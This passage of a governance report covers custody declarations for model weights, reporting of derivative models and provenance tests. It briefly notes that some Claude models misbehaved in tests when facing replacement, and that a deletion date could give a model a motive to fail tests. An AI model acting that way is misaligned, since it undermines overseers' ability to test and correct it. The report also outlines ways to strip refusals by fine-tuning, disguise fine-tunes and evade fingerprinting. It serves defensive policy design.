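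At the retest, the holder would first check the hash of the weights and repeat the original test under the original conditions, then test again with the new tools and larger budgets. If the first score matched the original and the second was higher, the improvement would be due to the tools and budgets. It would then apply to every stored copy of the weights, including any stolen years earlier.

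## Declaring where weights and checkpoints are and how many copies exist

To act on a worrying test result, the agency would need to know which copies of the medical model exist and who keeps them. The custody declaration would list each stored copy separately, with its file hash, format, location, storage device, keeper, purpose, protection, and planned deletion date.

Current proposals for AI inventories call for less. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that developers register each model and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Its summary list of fields includes the model's size, its training compute and the security standards protecting it, but not where the model is stored or how many copies exist. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* applies to anyone who creates or adapts a model. According to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for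 AI cyber security* (2025), developers should keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, track them and protect confidential weights proportionately. An entry reading "medical model, cloud storage" might be enough for an inventory of that kind, even though it doesn't show whether there is one copy or fifty.

### Hashes, trees and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one of the 1.1 trillion bits in the medical model's file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical. At two gigabytes a second, hashing the model takes just over a minute.

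A hash tree is more convenient for large archives. The holder divides a file into pieces, hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With 1,024 pieces, this takes ten rounds. The inspector only has to keep the root. To check one piece later, the inspector hashes it and combines the result with ten other hashes from the holder, one for each round. If the final result matches the root, the piece is unchanged. If 1% of the pieces were wrong, checking 300 at random would find at least one of them 95% of the time. A holder that had filled a drive with junk in place of missing checkpoints would be caught much sooner. A sample would probably miss a single altered weight, though, and only hashing everything would reliably find it.

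A digital signature shows who vouched for the file, which a hash alone doesn't. The holder uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the holder signs on the day training ends, it can't later claim it meant a different file. The agency could add its own signature and the date, so the holder couldn't backdate a replacement.

However, a dishonest holder could sign a weaker model and keep the real one. Outside testers should therefore compute the hash themselves from the file they test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running both the tests and the deployed model inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can prove what they are running. They doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to withstand attacks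 by a determined government.

Copies of the same weights can also have different hashes. Converting the weights to another file format changes the hash, even if every number stays the same, and so does adding a line of description at the top of the file. Splitting the file into thirty parts produces thirty new hashes. Encryption changes the hash too, and a well-run company will encrypt most of its copies. Copies encrypted with different keys won't match each other either.

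The agency could ask for two hashes, one of the file as stored and one of the weights, decrypted and arranged in a fixed order. The second hash would stay the same if the file format changed, but not if the model were compressed, because rounding each weight from sixteen bits to four changes the numbers. A compressed version counts as a derivative model, but its files still need an entry in the custody declaration. That entry should give the original's hash, along with the software and settings used to compress it. An inspector could then repeat the compression and compare hashes, provided the software gives identical results each time.

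Inspectors use the format field to determine how to read the file and how many bits each weight takes up. The format also matters for security, because some older formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. An agency should therefore require a format that holds only numbers and labels, such as safetensors.

Hashes help an inspector confirm the copies on the list, but they are nearly useless for recognising a deliberately disguised copy, because a thief can change a file's hash by changing one bit.

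### How much there is to list

A checkpoint from which training can resume is seven times the size of the 140-gigabyte file of finished weights. For each weight, it typically holds the two-byte weight itself, a more precise four-byte version, and two four-byte running averages that the training software uses to decide how much to change the weight next. That makes 14 bytes per weight and 980 gigabytes per checkpoint.

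If the holder saved a checkpoint every six hours during the 37 days of pretraining, it would have about 150 checkpoints, totaling about 147 terabytes. Sending them all over a ten-gigabit link would take about 33 hours, compared with two minutes for the finished weights. The archive's size offers less protection than it seems to, because a thief could discard the data needed only to resume training and cut the archive to 21 terabytes. Storing the weights at four bits each would reduce all 150 checkpoints to 5.25 terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

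The holder has little financial reason to delete files. Cloud storage costs very roughly $20 per terabyte per month, so keeping everything would cost about $3,000 a month, compared with the $4.6 million of chip time the project used.

These checkpoints are 150 different versions of the model, and there may be several copies of each. The declaration therefore needs separate counts of versions and stored copies. For example, a holder with one copy of each checkpoint and four copies of the final weights has 151 versions and 154 stored copies. To keep the form readable, the agency could let the holder group checkpoints with the same place, keeper, purpose and deletion date into one entry, with a root hash covering all of them.

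### What counts as a copy

A stored copy is a complete set of weights, or enough parts to rebuild one, on a device or set of devices. Backups count, including tapes in a warehouse, but automatic backups are easier to miss. Many storage systems keep deleted files for a month or so, and cloud services often keep duplicates in separate buildings without showing them to the customer, so an engineer might see one file where there are three. Each duplicate should count if someone who took it would have the whole model, so the holder would have to ask its cloud provider how the storage works.

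Copies need to be counted differently when files are split across disks. A storage system might cut the weights into eight pieces, compute three spare pieces from them, and put all eleven on separate drives, so that any eight can rebuild the file. This counts as one stored copy. Someone who stole three drives couldn't rebuild the model, but the holder still could. If there were sixteen pieces and any eight were enough, the drives would contain two copies, because they could be divided into two complete sets. The entry should say how many pieces there are and how many are needed to rebuild the file.

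It is more debatable whether to count weights in the memory of running servers. The medical model fits on two H100s, so a service using 40 H100s would have 20 complete sets of weights in memory at once. That number might double on Monday morning and halve at night, and the sets disappear when the machines lose power, so a list of them would quickly go out of date. The agency could leave them out of the count and instead ask which servers may load the model and how many may do so at once.

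This exclusion has to be narrow. Servers often store a copy of the weights on a local disk so that they can restart quickly, and a crashing program may accidentally create a stored copy by writing the contents of its memory to a file.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), considers how large a fragment of a model must be to be worth protecting. The report is based largely on interviews with specialists in AI and security. RAND was unsure whether 1% of a model's weights would be of any use to a thief, but thought a quarter might be dangerous if the model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. The report recommends assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory, because a thief may take only part of the model or a compressed version, and better techniques may be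 developed.

RAND intended that margin for limits on data leaving a server, but it would also be a sensible threshold for the declaration. The holder would list any fragment containing more than a tenth of the weights but would not count it as a complete copy. The holder could leave out smaller fragments unless it had enough of them to rebuild the model.

### Place, device, keeper and purpose

The European Union already has a rule similar to this part of the declaration. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, includes the objective of "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". Signatories are to meet it by keeping "a secure internal registry" of every device and location where they store parameters. The rule covers unreleased parameters until the developer makes them available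 for download or securely deletes them.

The code treats memory separately. Developers should decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory. They should also set up alerts that trigger when anyone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. These alerts would help keep the register accurate, since an engineer in a hurry may forget to record a copy.

The most important point for the agency is that the register is "internal". Signatories describe all their security measures in the Model Report they send to the EU's AI Office, so the Office would learn that a register exists, but they don't have to send it the entries. A signatory may also replace the register with another measure that achieves the same objective, if it explains why in the report. The register only has to list devices and locations, so a server holding five checkpoints could have a single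 line with no purpose or deletion date.

Most of the largest developers have signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The chapter was drafted on the assumption that its obligations would apply to between five and fifteen companies. Those companies should already have much of the information a custody declaration would require, so they would have little basis for objecting that it is impractical to collect.

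An agency would need to define "place" and "device" more tightly than the code does. A cloud region can cover several buildings tens of kilometres apart, so an inspector could not find the right building from the region's name alone. The entry should give the building, the room and the device's serial number. When a technician replaces a failed disk, the holder would record the new serial number and what happened to the old disk, which may still be readable.

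The keeper is the person who can grant or refuse access to the copy. If a cloud company owns the machine, the entry should name that company too, since its staff may be able to reach the hardware. Every copy should have exactly one keeper, because two keepers may each assume that the other is checking.

A stated purpose gives the agency grounds to question a copy, especially once that purpose no longer applies. For example, a copy the holder made for a three-week evaluation should not still be on a research server months later.

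*AI Model Registries* proposes confirming entries twice a year, which would be a reasonable minimum for copies that don't move. The agency would want an update on new copies within a day.

### Describing the protection

For the protection field, the agency could use RAND's five security levels. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should be able to stop, and the rules on copies get stricter with each higher level.

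| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Weights stay inside the organisation, behind access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Servers only, no laptops; the organisation prevents improper copies or regularly searches for them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed places; several people approve each new copy |
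| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND does not specify which models need which level. SL3 would be a sensible minimum for an exempted model because it is the first level designed to stop an employee from taking the weights home. Many companies might have to improve their security to reach it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading AI laboratories were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3.

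Every entry should state the copy's security level, because a company can protect one copy much better than another. RAND points out that thieves can still take a model from a well-defended company if less secure copies exist elsewhere. The holder should also list the security measures in place and the number of people who can read the weights. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have that access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

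Some of RAND's measures depend on frontier models being very large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also calls weights "uniquely defensible", since nobody can memorise a terabyte and it is hard to smuggle one out. The medical model, with 70 billion weights, is much smaller. In one of RAND's examples, a server lets out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take 285 years to leak, but a four-bit version of the medical model would take only ten. In another example, up to 50 approved researchers may each take out a gigabyte a month. If all 50 were corrupt, or one hacker had all their passwords, the compressed medical model could be removed in about three weeks. RAND acknowledges that limits on output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. An exempted model of this size would need tighter limits than those in RAND's examples, and the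 agency should ask what the limits are.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the top security level, out of reach. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out what companies would have to start building now to reach it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Their draft confines weights to "enclaves", each inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. This makes the declaration more important, because a drive in transit is a stored copy that has a location and a keeper and could be lost.

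RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic than the 2024 report, at least about facilities that only run finished models. It concludes that companies could build such centres to SL5 today with proven technology, including links that physically carry data in only one direction. These centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A medical model that hundreds of hospitals consult all day would be hard to run in one, although its backup copy would not need much connectivity.

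RAND has also extended the levels to "algorithmic insights", the ideas that make training work. It considers these harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed. A custody declaration can list files, but it can't help much with these ideas, because several engineers will know them and may change jobs.

RAND didn't write the 2024 benchmarks as legal requirements, and a company could easily put "SL3" on a form without meeting them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how American regulators enforce security under seven schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In the strictest approach they outline for AI, a developer registers its model and assesses itself, the government assigns a tier based on risk, and the developer submits a security plan. Officials review the plan, inspect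 the site and keep auditing it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues expect this approach to be the most secure and to cost companies the most.

In another of their approaches, the government authorises developers to sell to federal agencies and can revoke the authorisation if their security gets worse. A training exemption looks similar, but revoking it after the run loses most of its effect because the holder already has the model. The agency would need some other penalty, such as refusing future exemptions or suspending the holder's use of its chips.

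### Counting copies or capping them

A declaration could record how many copies there are, or the agency could set a maximum. RAND's security levels include both approaches. SL2 allows untracked copies as long as they meet the security rules. At SL3, the organisation approves a fixed number in advance, and several people, including a senior executive, have to agree to each new copy.

Requiring the holder only to declare how many copies exist is more flexible than capping the number, but it leaves an inspector in a weak position. If the holder declared four copies and the inspector finds a fifth, the holder can simply add it to the list. Under a cap of four, the fifth copy is a violation even if the holder declared it. A holder at the cap must also delete an old copy before making a new one, whereas without a cap it might never delete old copies.

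The case against a cap is that the number of copies is a crude measure of risk. Ten encrypted copies on offline drives are probably safer than one on a server with a careless administrator. A tight cap might also lead a holder to give up its backup or hide one. Since one stolen copy is as useful to a thief as ten, going from six copies to four only reduces the number of targets.

A cap still seems worthwhile if it allows for ordinary maintenance. The agency might permit four stored copies of the final weights, plus two more for up to 72 hours while the holder repairs a disk or moves to another building. The holder would declare the highest number of copies it had at any one time, much as states do for nerve agents. For checkpoints, a deadline for deleting surplus copies would do more good than a cap, because few developers still need 150 checkpoints one month after training ends.

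### Deleting or keeping the last copy

The agency will generally prefer deletion, which removes a target for theft and shortens the list, but some developers have promised to keep their weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, researchers can learn from old ones, and models might have morally relevant preferences about their fate. It was also concerned about safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

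That last reason applies directly to an exemption, because a planned deletion date could also give a model a motive to fail its tests. The motive would probably be weaker if the date did not depend on the test results.

The agency has its own reasons to want one copy to survive. It can't retest a model once every copy has been deleted. If police found a suspicious model on a criminal's server in 2035, investigators would want the original to compare it with. A stolen copy might also have an unexpected ability, and researchers would need the weights to study it safely.

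These aims conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's promise requires one copy of each released model and doesn't cover checkpoints. A holder could delete nearly all of the 150 checkpoints and three of its four copies of the final weights and still keep such a promise. The remaining copy could be stored on an encrypted offline drive under the agency's seal, with the decryption key split so that neither the holder nor the agency could decrypt the copy alone. Destroying the key later would have much the same effect as deleting the file, as long as nobody had kept a copy of the key.

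People mainly disagree about whether the holder should ever delete that last copy. The risk of theft over several decades probably outweighs the research value of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but keeping a model that has become unremarkable does little harm. If the exemption sets a deletion date, the agency could let the holder apply for an extension, and the holder would then have to justify keeping the model.

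### Keeping the list away from thieves

A thief could learn from a complete custody declaration where the weights are, which copy is least protected and whom to bribe. The agency would hold these declarations for every exempted model, and spies would try to steal them. Governments have lost comparable records before. RAND recounts how hackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to break into the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that affected tens of millions of security-clearance forms.

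START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, dealt with a similar problem. The two sides declared how many missiles and bombers they had and at which bases, and outsiders could see the totals. Under a separate agreement, the two sides also exchanged exact coordinates and site diagrams, which let inspectors find the silos. Neither side could make these public without the other's consent.

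An AI agency could copy this arrangement by publishing the number of copies and keeping their addresses in a confidential annex. The EU already treats sensitive information roughly this way. Companies give the AI Office unredacted Model Reports, except where national security law requires redactions, and the AI Act obliges the office to protect what it receives.

The comparison with START has limits. Each side could already photograph the other's silos from space, so the coordinates revealed little new, and knowing a missile's location didn't enable anyone to steal it. START also kept the coordinates from the public but gave them to the other party. A similar annex would do little for a holder that mainly feared American or Chinese spies, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would give both governments the addresses.

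The holder could keep the most sensitive details to itself until an inspection. It would write out each entry, add a long random number, hash the two together and give the agency only the hash. When inspectors asked to see entry 4, the holder would reveal the address and the random number, and the inspectors would check that they produced the hash on file. The holder therefore couldn't rewrite its list after learning which entry they had chosen. Without the random number, a spy could hash the address of every known data centre and look for a match. However, inspectors would not know where they were going until the holder told them, which would give it some time to prepare.

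A compromise is to tell the agency the city and level of protection at the outset, and to keep the room, serial number and keeper's name sealed. Job titles would be enough for the main form instead of names, since RAND treats bribery and extortion of staff as serious threats. Decryption keys should not appear anywhere in the declaration.

The security of a copy shouldn't depend much on keeping its address secret. Many attackers would break in over a network and wouldn't need the address, and the locations of large data centres are often public. If a copy is safe only while its location is secret, the holder should move or delete it.

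### A completed declaration

In this invented example, the medical run ended on 1 March 2030 and the holder filed its declaration two weeks later. Each hash is shortened to its first four characters.

| Summary | |
|---|---|
| Model | Medical research model, 70 billion weights |
| Exemption | Up to 3×10^24 FLOP |
| Date of declaration | 15 March 2030 |
| Versions | 152: final weights, 150 checkpoints and one four-bit version |
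| Stored copies | 155, including four of the final weights |
| Total size | 147.6 terabytes |
| Most copies of the final weights at any time | Six, on 9 March, during a move between servers |
| Copies in memory | No more than 20 at once, on 40 H100s at Site A |
| Fragments above a tenth of the weights | None |
| Places | Three; rooms, serial numbers and names in sealed entries |
| Signature | Holder's chief executive, over root hash e07b |

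| Entry | Contents, format and hash | Place and device | Keeper | Purpose | Protection | Planned deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final weights, safetensors, 140 GB, 9c4e | Site A, storage system with 11 drives, any 8 sufficient | Head of operations | Loading the servers that hospitals use | SL3, encrypted, 12 people with access | 1 March 2040 |
| 2 | Final weights, safetensors, 140 GB, 9c4e | Site B, storage server | Head of operations | Backup | SL3, encrypted, 4 people with access | 1 March 2040 |
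| 3 | Final weights, safetensors, 140 GB, 9c4e | Site A, server with no outside connection | Head of safety | Tests by outside laboratories | SL3, encrypted, 6 people with access | 30 September 2030, after the first retest |
| 4 | Final weights, safetensors, 140 GB, 9c4e | Site C, offline drive | Head of security | Reference copy | Encrypted, agency seal, key split between holder and agency | 1 March 2040, unless the agency grants an extension |
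| 5 | Three checkpoints with data for resuming training, 2.94 TB, root hash 71d0 | Site C, offline drives | Head of security | Retests of the versions strongest in virology and hacking; research on the model before safety training | Encrypted, agency seal | 1 March 2032 |
| 6 | 147 checkpoints with data for resuming training, 144.06 TB, root hash b25a | Site B, archive | Head of training | None, awaiting deletion | SL3, encrypted, 5 people with access | 14 April 2030 |
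| 7 | Four-bit version made from 9c4e, safetensors, 35 GB, 3fe8 | Site A, test server | Head of operations | Trial on cheaper hardware | SL3, encrypted, 5 people with access | 1 June 2030 |

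## Reporting fine-tunes and other derivative models

The medical model's custody declaration already lists one derivative, the four-bit version. Over ten years the holder would probably make dozens more, and anyone else with the weights could make them too. For each one, the agency would want to know which model it came from, what changed, and whether the old test results still apply. It would also want a way to recognise undeclared derivatives.

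### Ways of making a derivative

A fine-tuned model has the same number of weights as its parent, in the same arrangement, and most of their values have barely changed, so comparing the two files usually reveals the relationship. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate an exact probability for that relationship.

Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit computes one number from the layer's input. Reordering the units along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged, so two models that started from different random weights will have similar units in the same positions only by chance. A fine-tune, however, keeps its parent's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how well their positions agree. The researchers then calculate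 the probability that two unrelated models would agree that well by chance. They tried the test on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget.

Many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, which the software adds when the model runs. These add-ons are often less than 1% of the model's size. One for the medical model might take up 700 megabytes. It would be useless without the original, so an inspector could confirm the link by loading the two together. An add-on is far smaller than a tenth of the weights, so the holder wouldn't have to list it as a fragment, and the agency would need a separate rule requiring an entry for every add-on with the hash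 of the model it fits. Someone can also merge an add-on into the original weights, after which it looks like an ordinary fine-tune.

Merging combines the weights of several models of the same shape, usually as a weighted average. It requires no training and very little computation. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, showed how to recover the recipe. Their software samples the weights at the same positions in every model and looks for the shares α that best satisfy

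y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

Here y is the sample from the merged model and each x is the sample from a possible parent. The parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base model, so they are almost identical and a direct fit is unreliable. The software therefore subtracts the base from every sample and fits the differences, which are much less alike. For one merge, the maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the software recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

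The method also needs a list of candidate parents. If someone merged the medical model with a private model that the agency had never seen, the fitted shares could be misleading.

Compression is easier to trace, even if the holder has not recorded the settings needed to repeat it. Bin Adil and Aamir's software gave a compressed copy of a seven-billion-weight model a similarity of 0.998 to its original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. But at four bits per weight or fewer, rounding errors are about as large as the changes from a light fine-tune, and the software cannot tell them apart. A holder could therefore fine-tune away the medical model's safeguards, compress the result and declare it as a plain four-bit version. An inspector who repeated the compression would discover this, which is a good reason to require the settings.

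Developers can also prune a model by removing layers or units, or expand it by adding new ones and training further. Either change defeats tests that compare models layer by layer. The software from Bin Adil and Aamir found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers had expanded from 32 layers to 48. Zhu and colleagues' second test works on models with different architectures because it matches corresponding units before comparing them. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Unlike their first test, it doesn't give exact probabilities, but it reliably separated related models from unrelated ones, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch.

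A distilled student model need not contain any of its teacher's weights, so comparing weights cannot show that one was derived from the other. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore treat distilled models as outside what their tests can detect, as do Zhu and colleagues. The remaining evidence is the developer's training records and the student's behavior.

### How much further training should count

Drafters of an exemption could borrow a threshold from existing rules written for another purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the medical model, which took 2.8×10^24 FLOP without restarts, a third is about 9.3×10^23.

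The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed figure would be stricter on large models than small ones. It expects a modification that meets the threshold to change a model's capabilities or risks significantly, and acknowledges that few modifications currently do meet it. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model like this one drops to a third of 10^23, or 3.3×10^22 FLOP. Whether a hospital group that fine-tuned the medical model with 2×10^23 FLOP had a developer's duties could therefore depend on whether the holder had told it the original compute.

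The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. The developer's later changes, even distilling or merging, count as part of the same model. That is reasonable in a product law, since the same company remains responsible throughout. A custody declaration needs a different rule, because an inspector who finds a file with an unfamiliar hash has to know what it is, no matter who made it.

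The American AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation since rescinded, used a 25% test. According to an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule covered a closed model derived from an open-weight one (a model whose weights are public) only if the additional training exceeded 25% of the total training operations or 2.5×10^25 operations, whichever was higher. A quarter of the medical model's compute is 7×10^23 FLOP. If "total" includes the additional training, the figure rises to 9.3×10^23, the same as the European one. Neither figure would have mattered for the medical model, because its weights are not public and the alternative threshold of 2.5×10^25 is about nine times the compute of its whole training run.

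Scher and colleagues ban post-training runs above a much lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, so reporting such a run would not make it lawful. As with other training, any post-training run above 10^22 FLOP needs a report and approval beforehand. The drafters had older models in mind, but the draft defines post-training as any run after a model's pretraining. Read literally, that includes the medical model's own reinforcement learning, which took 2.8×10^23 FLOP. The exemption paragraph allows runs above the 10^24 FLOP limit but does not mention the post-training limit. An agency using this draft should make sure the exemption covers both limits.

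| Trigger | Level for the medical model (FLOP) | Equivalent further training (tokens) | Reached by a fine-tune of 2×10^23 FLOP? | Reached by a fine-tune of 4×10^19 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, one third of original compute | 9.3×10^23 | 2.2 trillion | No | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 25% test alone | 7×10^23 | 1.7 trillion | No | No |
| MIRI draft, ban on post-training | 10^23 | 240 billion | Yes | No |
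| MIRI draft, report and approval | 10^22 | 24 billion | Yes | No |

The larger fine-tune in the table would use about 480 billion tokens and cost roughly $280,000 in chip time. It is a substantial project, but it would not count under either percentage test. The smaller one would use 100 million tokens and about 30 chip-hours, which cost $60. That is 0.0015% of the original compute, and any plausible compute threshold low enough to include it would also include almost every experiment.

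A fine-tune of that size could still change the model's behaviour a great deal. Developers use comparatively little training to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and someone with the weights can undo much of the refusal behaviour with just as little training. The medical model might answer questions it previously refused, even though the fine-tune would add nothing to its knowledge of viruses.

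### Loopholes in a compute trigger

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked for ways to get a more capable model without crossing a threshold. The simplest is to split the training into smaller runs. Article IV of the MIRI draft doesn't require successive runs to be added together, so a holder could fine-tune the medical model fifty times, using 9×10^21 FLOP each time and 4.5×10^23 in total, and never file a report.

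Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, whether in one run or several. They derive the figure from earlier experiments on how loss falls as training compute rises. Loss in those experiments varied by about 1% by chance, so they wanted a 2% improvement before they counted it as real. That takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. For the medical model, 15% is 4.2×10^23 FLOP, so the fifty instalments together would just exceed it.

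Adding up the runs is a clear improvement and requires only one more line in the holder's spreadsheet. The 15% figure is less suitable for an exemption, because it marks the point where general ability has measurably improved, while the agency would worry about specific skills. A model can become much better at planning virology experiments without its overall loss falling by 2%. The two authors themselves mention an exception, a training method that greatly improved performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

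Reusing a trained model as a teacher saves more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques let a developer match an existing model with as little as a tenth of the compute. This is a rough average, and the savings in the experiments they cite range from 60% to a factor of 50. If the tenfold figure held for the medical model, a student model could match it with 2.8×10^23 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, that run would need approval but not an exemption, because it would be well within the 10^24 FLOP limit.

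They suggest two ways to bring the student under the stricter rules. A regulator could apply the full rules to any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or divide the threshold by ten whenever a developer reuses a model this way. The first seems better for exempted models because it does not depend on an estimate that will change, and the agency already knows which teachers it has authorised.

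They estimate that expanding a smaller model saves 20% to 76% of the compute, because part of the larger model is already trained. At the top of that range, a model that would normally take 3×10^24 FLOP needs only 7.2×10^23 on top of the smaller model's training. Their last loophole requires no training. Letting a model use 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each question can match the effect of roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. The weights and their hash stay the same, so a rule about derivatives would not cover this, and the agency would have to rely on its retests.

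### Capability, purpose or every derivative

An agency could instead require a report whenever a change makes the model more dangerous. This rule would address the agency's actual concern and would work for merges and add-ons as well as long training runs. But the holder would have to test each derivative to find out whether to report it. A thousand long attempts at hard problems, as in the final report, would cost about $40,000 in chip time, and nobody would spend that to check a $60 fine-tune. A short screening test would be affordable but would miss some improvements.

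A trigger based on purpose takes less work to apply. The exemption was for medical research, so a derivative for chemistry or software would need a report, and one for reading X-rays would not. But this trigger relies on the holder to describe its intentions honestly, and many dangerous uses of a medical model would look like medicine.

The remaining option is to list every derivative. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a category broad enough for this, "covered model derivatives", which Pistillo and Villalobos explain included unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned ones and copies combined with other software. Listing every derivative of the medical model would add little work, because only a few dozen people would have access to its weights and the holder has to list their stored copies anyway. The usual objection, that there are too many derivatives to list, applies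 better to models like Llama, which anyone can download and which already had more than 80,000 modified versions listed on Hugging Face at the end of 2024.

Listing everything is probably the best rule for an exempted model, provided that most entries are short. A research team that makes 200 experimental fine-tunes in a week and deletes 199 could report them as a group. The holder would run full tests only if a screening score rose, the training data concerned pathogens or hacking, the change affected safeguards, or the running total of compute passed a limit such as 10^22 FLOP. An ordinary entry might look like this, with invented details:

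| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Derivative | Radiology assistant, 70 billion weights, hash 5d12 |
| Parent | Final weights, hash 9c4e |
| Method | Fine-tuning of all weights |
| Data | 100 million tokens of anonymised radiology reports |
| Compute for this change | 4.2×10^19 FLOP |
| Running total since the original run ended | 6.1×10^20 FLOP, over nine changes |
| Screening tests | No rise in virology or hacking scores; refusals unchanged |
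| Stored copies | Custody entries 8 and 9 |

### Recognising a derivative nobody declared

Suppose a company starts selling a medical chatbot, and the agency suspects the chatbot runs on a stolen copy of the medical model. The agency cannot see the weights, so it has to work from the chatbot's answers.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short random prompts to a suspect model and its supposed parent, and count how often the next token is the same. Unrelated models sometimes agree, so they also compare the suspect with a set of control models. They classify the suspect as a derivative only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any control. Across more than 600 models, 80% to 90% of the true derivatives tested positive, and 90% to 95% of the positive results were correct.

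The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four random controls on the more varied of their two sets of models, fewer than 10% of positive results were correct. A specialised model needs specialised controls. They give the example of two independent medical diagnosis models whose answers are alike because medicine limits what they can sensibly say. Asking more questions can also make the results less accurate, because the test starts to detect weak similarities unrelated to descent. For the medical model, the agency would need several good medical models as controls, and there might not be many under a training ban.

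*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that a suspected derivative shares with the original model. The test gives the original 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that it gets wrong. For each of the 40, the original must choose the same wrong answer when the options are reordered and prefer it by a clear margin, and an unrelated model must seldom choose it. The suspected derivative then answers the same 40 questions. In one illustration, a related model matched the original's answer on 39 of them and an unrelated model on 10.

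The test covered 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related through fine-tuning, add-ons, merging, compression or distillation. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs tested positive, the new method detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while four older methods detected between 7% and 19%. These figures somewhat overstate the new method's advantage, because many of the original models received plain text while the suspected derivatives received prompts in a chat format, which disrupted the older methods. When all the models received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6% and the new method 89.8%.

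Neither group of researchers tested against someone trying to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues point out that their questions come mainly from one public collection, so a thief could train the stolen model to answer that collection differently. The agency could reduce this risk by writing its own questions and keeping them secret.

It would have better evidence if it could seize the suspect's weights, because it could compare them with a sealed reference copy. Bin Adil and Aamir tested their software on 13 models whose origins the publishers had documented. It picked the right parent every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong one. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%, and they describe it as no errors at this scale. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the internal signals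 associated with refusing a request. The method matched all 76 derivatives to the right one of six families, though the margin was narrowest for merges. For a model with several ancestors, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that returns the whole set of them at a chosen level of confidence, which suits merges better than a search for one parent.

Heavy training can weaken this evidence too. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports clear drops in similarity for some fine-tuned models under two weight-based fingerprints, though a newer method's scores stayed close to a perfect match. Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem. Shuffling the hidden units defeats Zhu and colleagues' exact test, which is why they built their second test. Bin Adil and Aamir also cite published attacks on fingerprints that researchers had thought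 robust.

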